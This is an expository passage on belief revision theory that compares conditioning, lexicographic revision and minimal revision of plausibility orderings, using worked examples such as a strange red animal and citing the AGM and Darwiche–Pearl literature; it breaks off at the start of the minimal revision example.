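# Conditioning, lexicographic revision and minimal revision: three policies for updating plausibility orderings

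## Plausibility orderings and the problem of repeated revision

Belief revision theory is a branch of logic and formal epistemology concerned with how an agent should change her beliefs when she receives new information, especially information that contradicts something she already believes. These beliefs are all-or-nothing. In *Belief Revision Theory*, Lin distinguishes Ann's being 95 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow, which probability theory deals with, from Ann's believing that it will rain, which she either does or does not.

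The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* dates belief revision as a separate field to the mid-1980s. Computer scientists needed procedures for updating databases, and philosophers, notably Isaac Levi, had begun to ask what makes a change of belief rational. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the AGM model, named after their initials, which is still the core of the theory. Alchourrón and Makinson came to the problem through studying changes in legal codes.

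Many models in this tradition describe an agent by a ranking of the ways the world might be, from most to least plausible. The agent needs a rule for revising this ranking when evidence arrives, because it will start from the new ranking when the next piece of evidence comes in. Conditioning, lexicographic revision and minimal revision have become the three standard policies for doing this. All three lead to the same beliefs after one piece of evidence, but they can lead to different beliefs after a second.

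### Worlds, orderings and beliefs

A possible world is one complete way things might be, at the level of detail the example uses. Suppose an animal is in the distance, and the only questions that matter are whether it is a bird and whether it is red. Then there are four worlds, in which the animal is a red bird, a bird of some other colour, a red animal that is not a bird, or neither red nor a bird. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. "The animal is red" is the set that contains the red bird world and the red non-bird world, and "the animal is a red bird" contains a single world. Evidence is also a proposition, and a world where the evidence A is true is called an A-world.

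A plausibility ordering ranks worlds by how plausible they are. It compares any two worlds, allows ties, and is transitive, so if x is at least as plausible as y, and y is at least as plausible as z, then x is at least as plausible as z. Mathematicians call this a total preorder. "x comes before y" always means that x is more plausible than y, but the ordering does not measure by how much. Rott (2009), in *Shifting Priorities*, explicitly warns against doing arithmetic with the positions.

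A plausibility ordering is usually pictured as a system of nested spheres, which David Lewis used in 1973 for his theory of counterfactual conditionals and Adam Grove brought into belief revision in 1988. The innermost sphere holds the most plausible worlds, the next one adds the second most plausible, and so on. Rott allows for worlds outside every sphere, which are inaccessible to the agent. If someone believes the animal is a bird but has no idea of its colour, the inner sphere holds the two bird worlds and the outer sphere holds all four worlds.

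An agent believes a proposition when it is true in all the most plausible worlds. The observer of the animal therefore believes that it is a bird. She believes neither that it is red nor that it is not red, since her inner sphere contains a world of each sort. With finitely many worlds, there are always some most plausible ones, so the definition always applies. It makes the agent a perfect logician, because whatever follows from her beliefs is also true in all those worlds, and so she believes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levi softens this idealisation by reading the model as describing what a person is committed to believing, whether or not she has drawn the consequences.

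Conditional beliefs can depend on worlds that are not the most plausible overall. The agent believes B given A when B is true in all the most plausible A-worlds. Given that the animal is red, the observer believes that it is a bird, because a red bird is more plausible than a red non-bird. Given that it is not a bird, she has no belief about its colour.

Two agents can share every belief but differ in their conditional beliefs, and so respond differently to the same new information. In an example from the same encyclopedia, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob's basic belief about Ms Smith is that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. Both men rank the same world as most plausible. Among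 the worlds where the party does not support the subsidy, however, Abe ranks the one where Ms Smith votes for it higher, and Bob the one where she votes against it. When they learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still believes that she will vote for it, but Bob comes to believe that she will not.

An agent's conditional beliefs are a plan for its next revision, and *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (2018) represents dispositions to revise as a set of conditional beliefs. These beliefs also determine the whole ordering, because world x comes before world y exactly when the agent believes that x is the actual world, given that one of the two is. A policy for changing the ordering is therefore the same as a policy for changing conditional beliefs.

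### A single revision

When evidence A arrives, the agent comes to believe whatever is true in all the most plausible A-worlds. In terms of spheres, she takes the smallest sphere that overlaps A, and the overlap becomes her new innermost sphere.

How much this changes her beliefs depends on which worlds the evidence is true in. Expected evidence is true in all the most plausible worlds, so her beliefs stay the same. Neutral evidence is true in some of those worlds and false in others, so she drops the worlds where it is false from the innermost sphere, gaining beliefs and losing none. Surprising evidence is false in all of the most plausible worlds. It contradicts her current beliefs, and she has to go outside the innermost sphere to find a world where it is true. The news about the party was surprising to Abe and Bob, which is why their different orderings began to matter.

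The AGM postulates are conditions on a single revision, stated without mention of worlds. There are eight:

1. Closure: the new beliefs include everything that follows from them.
2. Success: the agent believes the evidence.
3. Inclusion: she believes nothing that does not follow from her old beliefs and the evidence taken together.
4. Vacuity: if the evidence is compatible with her old beliefs, she keeps them all and adds the evidence with whatever then follows.
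5. Consistency: her new beliefs are consistent if the evidence is.
6. Extensionality: logically equivalent pieces of evidence lead to the same beliefs.
7. Superexpansion: anything she would believe after learning "A and B" follows from B together with what she would believe after learning A.
8. Subexpansion: if B is compatible with what she would believe after learning A, then after learning "A and B" she believes all of that, and B, and whatever follows.

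Revision by an ordering satisfies the AGM postulates. The last two hold because, if some of the most plausible A-worlds are also B-worlds, those are exactly the most plausible worlds of "A and B". Katsuno and Mendelzon proved in 1991 that the revision operators definable from plausibility orderings are exactly those that satisfy the postulates, as Booth and Meyer (2011) recall in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*. Anyone who accepts the postulates can therefore treat the agent as if she had an ordering.

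Not everyone accepts these postulates. Success rules out an agent who finds some statements so implausible that nothing could make her believe them. Lin adapts a case against Vacuity from Robert Stalnaker. An agent believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, so she gives up her beliefs about those two and keeps the one about Satie. Then she learns that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. This is compatible with everything she now believes, since Verdi might be French. Yet it seems reasonable for her to stop believing that Satie is French, because all three composers must share a nationality and her initial evidence pointed both ways. An agent with a plausibility ordering cannot do this. After the first report, her most plausible worlds make Verdi and Bizet both Italian or both French, with Satie French throughout, and the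 second report leaves only the worlds where all three are French. Lin treats the case as the start of an argument, since a defender of Vacuity may still explain it away. The case does not help us choose among the three policies, because they all accept the evidence and keep old beliefs that the evidence does not contradict.

### What the postulates leave open

After revising by A, the agent has new beliefs, but it also needs a new plausibility ordering for the next revision. The AGM postulates determine only which worlds come first in the new ordering, namely the most plausible A-worlds in the old one. As Booth and Meyer point out, the postulates place no restriction on the order of the remaining worlds. Lehmann (1994) describes the same gap in terms of theories, which are logically closed sets of beliefs. The postulates govern how a given theory changes under different inputs, but do not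 seem to constrain how two different theories change under the same input.

This means that only some cases of two revisions in a row have an answer. If the second input is compatible with what the agent believes after the first, Vacuity and the last two postulates together require her to end up with the beliefs that a single revision by the conjunction of the two inputs would have given her. If the second input is surprising, in that it contradicts those beliefs, there is no constraint, as Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013) note in *When is an example a counterexample?*

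An example from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, which Booth and Meyer retell, shows the gap. We meet a strange animal that appears to be a bird, and we believe that it is one. As it comes closer, we see clearly that it is red. To settle any doubt, we call in a bird expert, who examines the animal and concludes that it is not a bird. Should we still believe that it is red?

The story does not spell out an ordering, but the simplest one that suits it is the ordering from the beginning of this discussion, in which colour and kind have nothing to do with each other:

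| Position | Worlds |
|---|---|
| First (tied) | red bird; bird of another colour |
| Second (tied) | red non-bird; non-bird of another colour |

The first input is "it is red", which is neutral. The second is "it is not a bird", which is surprising both before and after the first.

Once we have seen the colour, the AGM postulates require the red bird to stand alone in first place. The other three worlds may follow in any of thirteen orders, counting those with ties. The red non-bird may come before the non-bird of another colour, come after it, or tie with it. So when the expert speaks, we may come to believe that the animal is red, or that it is not red, or have no opinion about its colour, and each outcome is consistent with all eight postulates. The second outcome is absurd, because nobody in the story has said anything to suggest that the animal is not red.

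In *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, Darwiche and Pearl (1997) concluded that the AGM postulates are too weak to preserve conditional beliefs rationally, and proposed four more. Wolfgang Spohn had described the problem in 1988. Disagreement about how to solve it has continued, and *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* opens with the judgement that the classical AGM approach still has no fully satisfactory solution.

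Part of the trouble lies in the original notation, in which revision takes a set of beliefs and a piece of evidence and returns a new set of beliefs. Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2014), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, call such a method memory-free. They observe that most standard revision methods are not memory-free, because the result also depends on the old plausibility ordering, a "hidden parameter" that is not part of the set of beliefs. Abe and Bob, for example, started with the same beliefs and received the same news, but ended up with different beliefs. Darwiche and Pearl addressed this by making revision an operation on whole epistemic states, which contain the agent's beliefs and everything else she needs to revise them. They also weakened Extensionality, so that equivalent evidence has to produce the same beliefs only in agents whose entire states are the same.

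### Three policies and their names

Each of the three standard policies turns an old ordering and a piece of evidence into a complete new ordering, which the next revision can then use. Conditioning deletes every world where the evidence is false and keeps the order of the rest. Lexicographic revision puts all the worlds where the evidence is true ahead of all the others and keeps the old order inside each group. Minimal revision takes the most plausible worlds where the evidence is true, moves only those to the front, and keeps the old order among the rest.

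There are other candidates. *Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity* (2019) lists the three principal operators in the literature as minimal, lexicographic and restrained revision. Restrained revision, which Booth and Meyer introduced, begins like minimal revision, then breaks every remaining tie between a world that fits the evidence and one that does not, in favour of the one that fits.

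The names for these policies vary between research groups. Researchers in dynamic epistemic logic, a family of logics with formulas for the effects of events such as announcements, use their own terms. Van Benthem (2007), in *Dynamic logic for belief revision*, models the public announcement of a fact as the deletion of worlds and distinguishes it from "soft" information, such as a card player's smile, which makes some worlds more plausible but rules out none. Rott uses "radical revision" for what Krister Segerberg calls "irrevocable revision". Computer scientists often keep the names "natural revision", for the rule Craig Boutilier proposed in the 1990s, and "lexicographic revision", for the one Abhaya Nayak developed in the same years. *Iterated belief revision* (2025) still uses both.

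| Where the names occur | Conditioning | Lexicographic revision | Minimal revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic epistemic logic | update; public announcement | radical upgrade | conservative upgrade |
| Rott | radical revision | moderate revision | conservative revision |
| Booth and Meyer | radical revision | lexicographic revision | natural revision |
| *Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity* | irrevocable revision | lexicographic revision | natural revision |

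The term "radical" refers to different operations in this literature. Rott's radical revision permanently removes worlds. The radical upgrade of dynamic epistemic logic, which Pacuit and colleagues use, is lexicographic revision. It removes no worlds, so a world it sends to the back can return to the front when later evidence favours it. Rott's "very radical revision" is a third operation. As *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021) defines it, it keeps the worlds where the evidence is false but puts them all on one last level, erasing any order they had among themselves.

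Outside dynamic epistemic logic, many authors reserve the word "update" for news that the world has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent who knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells her that there is a book, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If someone tells her that a visitor has just put a book there, she should not conclude this, because the magazine may already have been on the table. Conditioning, lexicographic revision and minimal revision all concern news like that in the first case, where the agent learns more about a world that has not changed.

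## Conditioning: deleting the worlds the evidence rules out

Baltag and colleagues define conditioning, the policy of deleting the worlds where the evidence is false, with two intersections. Let S be the set of worlds that the agent considers possible, and let x ≤ y mean that x is at least as plausible as y. After learning A she has a new set of worlds and a new ordering:

S′ = S ∩ A

≤′ = ≤ ∩ (S′ × S′)

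The new ordering compares only the surviving worlds, and it compares them exactly as the old one did.

In the example of the strange animal, the agent conditions first on "it is red" and then on "it is not a bird".

| Stage | Remaining worlds, most plausible first | What she believes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | red bird and bird of another colour (tied); red non-bird and non-bird of another colour (tied) | It is a bird |
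| After "it is red" | red bird; red non-bird | It is a red bird |
| After "it is not a bird" | red non-bird | It is red and not a bird |

The AGM postulates left open what she should believe about the colour at the end. If she conditions, she still believes that the animal is red, because she deleted the worlds where it is any other colour when she saw it. This is the sensible answer, but she now has only one world left, so she treats it as beyond doubt. If she walks round the animal and finds that the red was only the evening light, she can't believe this, because she has deleted every world in which it is true.

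### The likeness to probability

Conditioning closely resembles the rule of the same name in probability theory. An agent with probabilities who learns E gives probability zero to every world where E is false, and divides the probability of each remaining world by the old probability of E. Suppose she gives each of the two bird worlds a probability of 0.4 and each of the two non-bird worlds 0.1. When she learns that the animal is red, the probability of the red bird world rises to 0.8 and that of the red non-bird world to 0.2. The red bird world is still four times as probable as the red non-bird world. A plausibility ordering has no ratios, so conditioning preserves only the order of the remaining worlds.

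Ranking functions, which Spohn introduced, lie between the two. They give each world a degree of disbelief (0, 1, 2 and so on), and the rank of a proposition is the lowest rank of any world where it is true. *Belief Revision II* (Huber 2014) presents a rule for them called plain conditionalization, which applies when the agent becomes certain of E. The new rank of a proposition B is the old rank of "B and E" minus the old rank of E. This subtraction corresponds to division in the probabilistic case, and it lowers the most plausible surviving worlds to rank 0. Propositions incompatible with E get an infinite rank, although Spohn also has a more general rule that can give them a finite rank.

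The comparison with probability fails if we equate believing something with giving it probability 1. Evidence that contradicted a belief would then have probability zero, and conditioning on it would require dividing by zero. In a plausibility ordering, the agent can disbelieve a world and still keep it in the ordering, so she could condition on the expert's report even though she had believed that the animal was a bird.

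### What the agent keeps

After conditioning on A₁, …, Aₙ, the agent is left with the worlds in S ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ.

Each past observation is true in every remaining world, so the agent still believes all of them. Baltag and colleagues call this strong data retention. The order of the observations does not affect the final result, because intersection does not depend on order. If the expert had spoken first, the agent would have kept the two non-bird worlds and had no opinion about the colour. Seeing that the animal was red would then have left her with the same single world. Repeating an observation changes nothing, since the worlds where it is false are already gone.

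Conditioning on A and then on B therefore has the same effect as conditioning once on "A and B". According to Rott, conditioning is the only policy that satisfies this equation, given the AGM postulates for single revisions. To see why, suppose an agent's policy satisfies the equation and she has just learned A. Take two A-worlds, x and y, and let B be the proposition that one of them is the actual world. Learning B now must have the same effect as learning "A and B" would have had before she learned A. But "A and B" is equivalent to B, so x and y must still be in their old order. Now take a world z where A is false, and let B be the proposition that z is the actual world. Then "A and B" is a contradiction, so the agent has no consistent way to accept B, and z must no longer be in her ordering. The policy is therefore conditioning, since it keeps the order of the A-worlds and removes the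 rest.

Evidence that the agent already believes never changes her beliefs, but it can change the ordering behind them. Baltag and colleagues give an example with two worlds, s and t, where s is more plausible. A proposition q is true in s and false in t, so the agent believes q. If she then observes q, she deletes t. Her beliefs stay the same, but she has no world left where q is false. Before the observation, learning that q was false would have led her to believe that t was the actual world. Evidence leaves her whole state unchanged only if it is true in every remaining world, which is how Baltag and colleagues define knowing it. Conditioning therefore turns observations into knowledge by deleting the worlds where they are false.

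### When no worlds remain

Each time the agent conditions, her new set of worlds is a subset of the old one, so no later evidence can restore a world she has deleted. The surviving worlds keep their relative order, so she can find one more plausible than another only if her prior already ranked them that way. *Iterated belief revision* surveys what different policies can achieve over a series of revisions, and notes that conditioning cannot produce an arbitrary ordering from one in which all worlds are tied, or turn an ordering upside down.

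Conditioning has a more serious problem when new evidence contradicts earlier evidence. If the agent conditions on A and later on "not A", no worlds remain. Every proposition is then trivially true in all her most plausible worlds, because there are none. By the definition of belief, she believes every proposition and its negation. More evidence cannot help her, since the intersection of the empty set with any set is empty.

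Surprising evidence does not by itself eliminate every world. The expert's report contradicted what the agent believed about the animal, but not anything she had conditioned on. If she had treated her first glimpse as evidence and conditioned on "it is a bird", she would have deleted both non-bird worlds, and conditioning on the expert's report would then have deleted the rest. Someone who uses this policy therefore has to decide which of her opinions are evidence and which are only part of her prior, and a mistake can leave her with no worlds.

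The contradiction can involve more than two observations. Suppose the agent learns that the animal is red or a bird, then that it is not red, and then that it is not a bird. Any two of these reports are compatible, but all three together rule out every world.

Baltag and colleagues state that conditioning, like lexicographic and minimal revision, satisfies all the AGM postulates. Rott says that methods able to make ordinary evidence as certain as a logical truth violate the Consistency postulate. They assume different things about what evidence can arrive. As long as each input is true in at least one remaining world, conditioning satisfies all eight postulates, as any revision by a plausibility ordering does. For most of their paper, Baltag and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that every observation is true in the actual world. If any logically consistent sentence may arrive, Consistency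 fails, because the agent may receive one, such as "the animal is not red", after she has deleted all the worlds where it is true. The other seven postulates still hold, though in such a case Success holds only because she believes everything.

Conditioning also violates one of the four postulates that Darwiche and Pearl added for repeated revision. As Booth and Meyer explain it, when an input contradicts the one before it, the later input should prevail and lead to the same beliefs as if it had come alone. An agent who conditions on both inputs ends up with inconsistent beliefs.

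A special rule can be added for evidence that fits no remaining world. Rott mentions the option of leaving the agent's ordering unchanged. This preserves Consistency but violates Success, because the agent ignores the evidence. Huber defines conditional ranks so that, given a proposition of infinite rank, every consistent proposition has rank 0. An agent who revised this way would lose all her beliefs except logical truths, and would not believe the evidence.

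Rott's very radical revision avoids both problems because it moves the ruled-out worlds to a single last level instead of deleting them. If the agent sees that the animal is red and then learns that it is not, the two worlds where it is another colour become jointly most plausible. She believes the new report but no longer has an opinion on whether the animal is a bird, because the policy erased the order of those two worlds when she saw that the animal was red.

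### Irrevocable revision

*Irrevocable Belief Revision in Dynamic Doxastic Logic* (Segerberg 1998) models reasoning from suppositions as a form of revision that cannot be undone. Segerberg had in mind debates in which participants accept some common ground "for the sake of argument". They need not believe it, but they are committed to it for as long as the debate lasts. Someone who no longer wants to honour the commitment is in effect leaving the debate, perhaps to start another with different commitments.

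Two years later, Fermé's *Irrevocable Belief Revision and Epistemic Entrenchment* studied Segerberg's axioms for this kind of revision. The axioms describe an agent by two sets of sentences, her beliefs K and her commitments V, which are part of K. When she learns A, she adds A to V along with everything that then follows, so V can only grow. K changes much as the AGM postulates require, but the axioms weaken Consistency, guaranteeing consistent beliefs only if V does not already imply that A is false. Another axiom makes revising by two sentences in succession equivalent to revising once by their conjunction.

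These axioms describe conditioning in terms of sentences. V contains what is true in all the remaining worlds, and K contains what is true in the most plausible of them. Worlds where some commitment is false are inaccessible and lie outside every sphere. In the example with s and t, the sentence q starts out in K but not in V. Observing q adds it to V and leaves K unchanged, but the agent then responds completely differently to "not q". Fermé reports that he first tried to do without a separate set V, by counting a sentence as a commitment if revising K by its negation led to inconsistency. But John Cantwell pointed out that the result of a revision depends on the agent's history as well as on K.

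Fermé also showed how to build the same policy from epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of sentences by how reluctant the agent is to give them up. Usually only logical truths have the highest rank, but Fermé gives it to all the sentences in V. After the agent learns A, each sentence B takes the rank that "if A then B" had before. A itself gets the highest rank, because "if A then A" is a logical truth. Fermé proved that these revisions are exactly those that satisfy Segerberg's axioms.

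Deleting worlds permanently does little harm in a debate, because the participants can keep their real plausibility orderings and go back to them afterwards. Running out of worlds can even be useful because, as in a proof by contradiction, it shows that the suppositions cannot all be true together, given whatever else the participants have ruled out.

Outside suppositional reasoning, conditioning is defensible when the evidence is certain to be true. Dynamic epistemic logicians call such evidence hard information. If the actual world is in the agent's initial set and every observation is true in it, she never deletes it, so she always has at least one world left. She is also right to exclude every world she deletes. Baltag and colleagues prove that, under such conditions and with a suitable prior, conditioning finds the truth whenever any learning method can.

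Conditioning is much harder to defend when the source is merely reliable. Suppose an instrument gives a false reading one time in a hundred, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false reading in a hundred is about 63 per cent, and conditioning on a single false reading deletes the actual world. The agent may not notice, because a false report can be consistent with everything else she has learned. If the animal really is a red bird and the expert mistakenly said it was not a bird, she ends up with consistent beliefs, one of which is false. If the expert then says it was a bird after all, conditioning on the correction leaves her with no worlds.

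## Lexicographic revision: putting all worlds that fit the evidence first

An agent who revises lexicographically reorders her worlds and deletes none. In the definition that Baltag and colleagues give, her set of worlds S stays the same when she learns A, and x ≤′ y holds in the new ordering in two cases:

1. A is true in x and false in y.
2. A is true in both worlds or false in both, and x ≤ y held in the old ordering.

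In the first case the old ordering makes no difference. The least plausible A-world overtakes even the most plausible world where A is false.

The strange animal now gives the following orderings.

| Stage | Worlds, most plausible first | What she believes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | red bird and bird of another colour (tied); red non-bird and non-bird of another colour (tied) | It is a bird |
| After "it is red" | red bird; red non-bird; bird of another colour; non-bird of another colour | It is a red bird |
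| After "it is not a bird" | red non-bird; non-bird of another colour; red bird; bird of another colour | It is red and not a bird |

She still believes that the animal is red after the expert's report, because seeing the colour put the red non-bird ahead of the other non-bird. Conditioning gave the same answer, but lexicographic revision keeps all four worlds. If she later finds that the red was only the evening light, the input "it is not red" moves the two worlds where the animal is not red to the front, with the non-bird first. She then stops believing that the animal is red but still believes the expert's report that it is not a bird.

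### Comparing worlds by their latest difference

After revision by A₁, …, Aₙ in that order, the relative position of two worlds depends on the latest input that is true in one and false in the other. The world where that input is true comes first. If no input separates the two worlds, they keep their relative position from the prior ordering.

The proof is by induction on the number of inputs. With no inputs, the ordering is the prior. Suppose the description is correct after n − 1 inputs, and Aₙ arrives. If Aₙ separates the two worlds, it is the latest input to do so, and the first case of the definition puts the world where it is true ahead. If Aₙ does not separate them, the second case keeps their order after n − 1 inputs, and the latest input that separates them, if any, is unchanged.

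The name comes from dictionaries, which order words in the same way. A dictionary compares two words by the first letter at which they differ and ignores all later letters. Here the latest input corresponds to the first letter and the prior to the last.

| World | Not a bird? (latest input) | Red? (earlier input) | Place in the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red non-bird | yes | yes | second |
| Non-bird of another colour | yes | no | second |
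| Red bird | no | yes | first |
| Bird of another colour | no | no | first |

The rows are in dictionary order if "yes" comes before "no". The prior favours the two birds, but it has no effect here because the inputs already separate every pair of worlds.

It follows that when the same input arrives several times, only its last occurrence counts. A hundred reports that the animal is red carry no more weight than one, and a single later report that it is not red overrides them all. It also follows that a tie, once broken, never returns. Unlike conditioning, lexicographic revision can reverse an ordering. It can also turn any prior into any ordering without ties, if the agent receives inputs that each single out one world, starting with the world that is to come last and ending with the one that is to come first.

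An agent who revises lexicographically cannot rule anything out, because every world she started with remains somewhere in her ordering. *Iterated belief revision* describes a state of mind in which clouds and hunger are certain and nothing else is possible, and notes that some policies satisfy all the usual postulates but never lead to such a state. The lexicographic agent never reaches it by deleting the alternatives.

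We can also work out her beliefs quickly if each input is true in at least one of her worlds. We go through the inputs from latest to earliest, keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept and skipping the rest. Then we take the worlds where all the kept inputs are true, and she believes whatever is true in all of those that are most plausible under the prior.

This can bring back an input she had given up. Suppose she hears first that the animal is red, then that it is a bird of another colour, and finally that it is not a bird. The second report makes her give up the first. The third contradicts the second, so she skips the second and accepts the first again, because it is consistent with the third. She ends up believing that the animal is red and not a bird.

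### When the inputs are consistent

If all the inputs are true together in at least one of the agent's worlds, lexicographic revision and conditioning lead to the same beliefs. If every input is true in world x and some input is false in world y, then any input that separates them is true in x, so lexicographic revision puts x ahead of y. The worlds where every input is true therefore come first, in their prior order. Conditioning would leave only these worlds, in the same order. The two policies also give the same conditional beliefs, given any proposition that is true in at least one of these worlds.

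Baltag and colleagues prove that, as a result, the agent continues to believe every observation if all of them are true in the actual world. If observations can be false, she may have to stop believing some of them, because a later one can contradict an earlier one.

The agent reorders the less plausible worlds, which she falls back on if the most plausible ones are ruled out, even when evidence only confirms what she believes. In an example from the same paper, she ranks s as most plausible, then t, then u, and the proposition p is true only in s and u. She already believes p. When she observes it, s stays first, but u overtakes t. Her beliefs don't change, but if she later learns that s is not the actual world, she will believe that u is. Without the observation, she would have chosen t.

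Changing the order of consistent inputs leaves the front block alone, so it does not affect her beliefs. It does affect the reserve. Suppose the expert speaks before she sees the animal's colour:

| Order of the inputs | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red", then "not a bird" | red non-bird | non-bird of another colour | red bird | bird of another colour |
| "Not a bird", then "red" | red non-bird | red bird | non-bird of another colour | bird of another colour |

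Either way she believes that the animal is red and not a bird. Suppose she then learns that at least one of the two reports was wrong, so the animal is not a red non-bird. She keeps the later report and rejects the earlier one, which is the report of the colour in the first row and the expert's report in the second.

### Nayak's rule and the reasons for it

Booth and Meyer trace lexicographic revision to Nayak's 1993 work, although Spohn stated and rejected the idea in 1988. Nayak developed the rule in a 1994 paper and returned to it in 2003 with Maurice Pagnucco and Pavlos Peppas.

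The 1994 version is more general than the one above. Booth explains in *The lexicographic closure as a revision process* that Nayak departed from the AGM model by requiring a revision to produce a new ranking as well as new beliefs, and by making the input itself a ranking. For example, a witness might say that the animal was red or, failing that, orange, and certainly no other colour if either of those was possible. Nayak ranked sentences by entrenchment, but Booth restates the operation as sorting worlds first by their level in the input, then by the prior within each level. A single proposition is an input with two levels, the worlds where it is true and the worlds where it is false. In *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, Jin and Thielscher (2006) call this special case revision with "naked evidence".

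Lexicographic revision was designed partly to protect what the agent has already learned. Jin and Thielscher credit Nayak and his co-authors with observing that an agent can obey the AGM postulates and Darwiche and Pearl's additions and still have to cancel everything she has learned as soon as one observation contradicts her beliefs. Lexicographic revision prevents this. When a second input arrives, she keeps the first whenever the two are logically consistent, however implausible she had found the combination. This property is called recalcitrance.

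Booth and Meyer reconstruct another argument, which starts from the Success postulate. This postulate gives the newest input priority over everything else, on the principle that the most recent information is best. Each earlier input had the same priority when it arrived. If more recent inputs should consistently take priority over older ones, then the second newest input should outrank the third newest, and so on back to the prior.

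*On Mixed Iterated Revisions* shows how to reduce ten operations for changing beliefs to three, one of which is lexicographic revision.

### Does later evidence deserve priority?

Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006), in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, argue that if the world is not changing, there is no reason to give priority to recent evidence. They imagine someone who misses a party and comes home to three messages on an answering machine, each from a friend who was there. The order of the messages is irrelevant. Historians may even have reason to prefer the older of two reports about an ancient event, because its author was closer to what happened.

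Delgrande and colleagues' argument depends on what a plausibility ordering represents. If it represents background knowledge about what is normal, and observations are certain facts about the case at hand, then the agent has no reason to change the ordering. She can look up the most plausible worlds where all her observations are true. If the ordering instead represents uncertain evidence about the case itself, then her prior beliefs and her new observations are the same kind of thing, and they argue that she should merge the two according to how reliable each is.

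In their model, every observation has a level of reliability, and several observations can share a level. The agent deals with the most reliable level first, and nothing on a lower level can make her give up what she has accepted from a higher one. Suppose all three friends are equally reliable, and two of them say that the party ended before midnight while the third says that it went on later. One method of merging considers every consistent set of messages to which no other message can be added without contradiction, and accepts only what follows from all of these sets, which leaves the time open. Another method counts messages and accepts what the two friends say. An agent who revises lexicographically believes whichever friend left the last message.

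Booth and Meyer give a case where lexicographic revision goes wrong. On holiday in a wildlife park, we see a creature that is clearly red but too far away for us to tell whether it is a bird. A local man tells us that, since it is red, it is a bird. Then the creature comes closer and we see that it is not a bird. Lexicographic revision keeps the two latest inputs, "if it is red, it is a bird" and "it is not a bird", which together imply that the creature is not red. We ought to keep believing that it is red and conclude that the man was mistaken. Merging by reliability gives this answer if we rank both of our own observations above his remark.

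A defender of lexicographic revision can first point out that the order of the inputs affects beliefs only when the inputs conflict. If the three messages are consistent with one another, the listener ends up with the same beliefs whatever order she plays them in. This narrows the objection, but a revision policy is needed most when the evidence conflicts.

She can also say that later evidence is often better, because people look for better evidence when they are in doubt. In the story of the strange animal, each look is better than the last. Delgrande and colleagues accept that later evidence is sometimes more reliable, but regard such cases as special. Jin and Thielscher similarly suggest that putting every world that fits the new evidence first is suitable only when the agent has full confidence in that evidence.

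Change in the world is a weaker reason for giving recent reports priority. Delgrande and colleagues agree that recent reports deserve priority when the world may have changed since the older ones. But they also cite Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern's point that a changing world can be described by propositions that do not change, such as "the door was open at noon". A report that the door was open at noon does not conflict with a report that it was shut at one o'clock, so neither needs priority. If both reports are about noon, the later one has no special claim to priority.

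The defender's best reply uses a theorem from the same paper. Delgrande and colleagues show that their own postulates for merging, together with one of Darwiche and Pearl's, allow only one method when each level of reliability has exactly one observation. The method goes through the observations from the most reliable to the least, keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept. This is the procedure described above for working out beliefs after lexicographic revision, with reliability in place of recency. Lexicographic revision is then a sound way to combine strictly ranked evidence, as long as the agent processes it from the least reliable item to the most reliable. Booth uses Nayak's operation like this for rules of thumb such as "birds normally fly". He starts with an agent who has no opinions and revises by the rules in order of specificity rather than time, with the most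 specific last, so that "penguins normally do not fly" prevails over the rule about birds.

This reply requires the agent to remember her evidence and its sources, though revising an ordering was attractive because it let her forget both. Evidence does not arrive in order of reliability, so when a weak report follows a strong one, she has to insert it at an earlier point. She cannot work out where from her current ordering, because it does not record the inputs that produced it. She also cannot give two conflicting reports equal weight, since one of them must come later.

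The theorem also relies on the one postulate of Darwiche and Pearl's that Delgrande and colleagues consider doubtful, which conditioning violates. Under this postulate, a later input that contradicts an earlier one cancels the earlier one completely, even if the two disagree only in part. Suppose someone tells the agent in a single report that the animal is a red bird, and the expert then says that it is not a bird. If she started from the usual prior, she loses her opinion about the colour. She would have kept it if she had received "it is red" and "it is a bird" as separate inputs. It seems wrong that her opinion about the colour should depend on how the first speaker divided up the information.

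Merging by reliability is also limited, because no number of agreeing witnesses can outweigh a single witness on the level above. Softer priorities would make this possible, but Delgrande and colleagues leave them to future research.

A related difficulty is that lexicographic revision always ranks the prior below every input. This seems right in an example from Darwiche and Pearl. We initially believe that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder, then get persuasive evidence pointing to John, and later persuasive evidence pointing to Mary. Lexicographic revision leads us to conclude that both were involved, which Darwiche and Pearl consider correct. In the wildlife park, the rule also keeps the last two inputs at the expense of our initial belief, but there the result is wrong, because that belief came from looking at the creature, whereas our initial belief about the murder was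 an assumption.

General knowledge in the prior can also deserve more weight than lexicographic revision gives it. In an example from *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, we hear that a woman is a professional archer and then that she missed a target at five yards. Since professionals hardly ever miss at that distance, we may reasonably stop believing she is a professional. Lexicographic revision does not allow this, because it is logically possible for a professional to miss.

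## Minimal revision: Boutilier's rule of least change

An agent who revises minimally moves only the most plausible worlds that fit the evidence to the front, which is the least she can do to believe it. Let min(A) be the set of the most plausible A-worlds in the old ordering. After she learns A, x ≤′ y holds in the new ordering in two cases:

1. x is in min(A).
2. Neither x nor y is in min(A), and x ≤ y held in the old ordering.

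The worlds in min(A) were tied before the revision and stay tied. An A-world outside min(A) gets no advantage over the worlds where A is false. This makes a difference in the strange animal example when the expert speaks.

| Stage | Worlds, most plausible first | What she believes |
|---|---|---|
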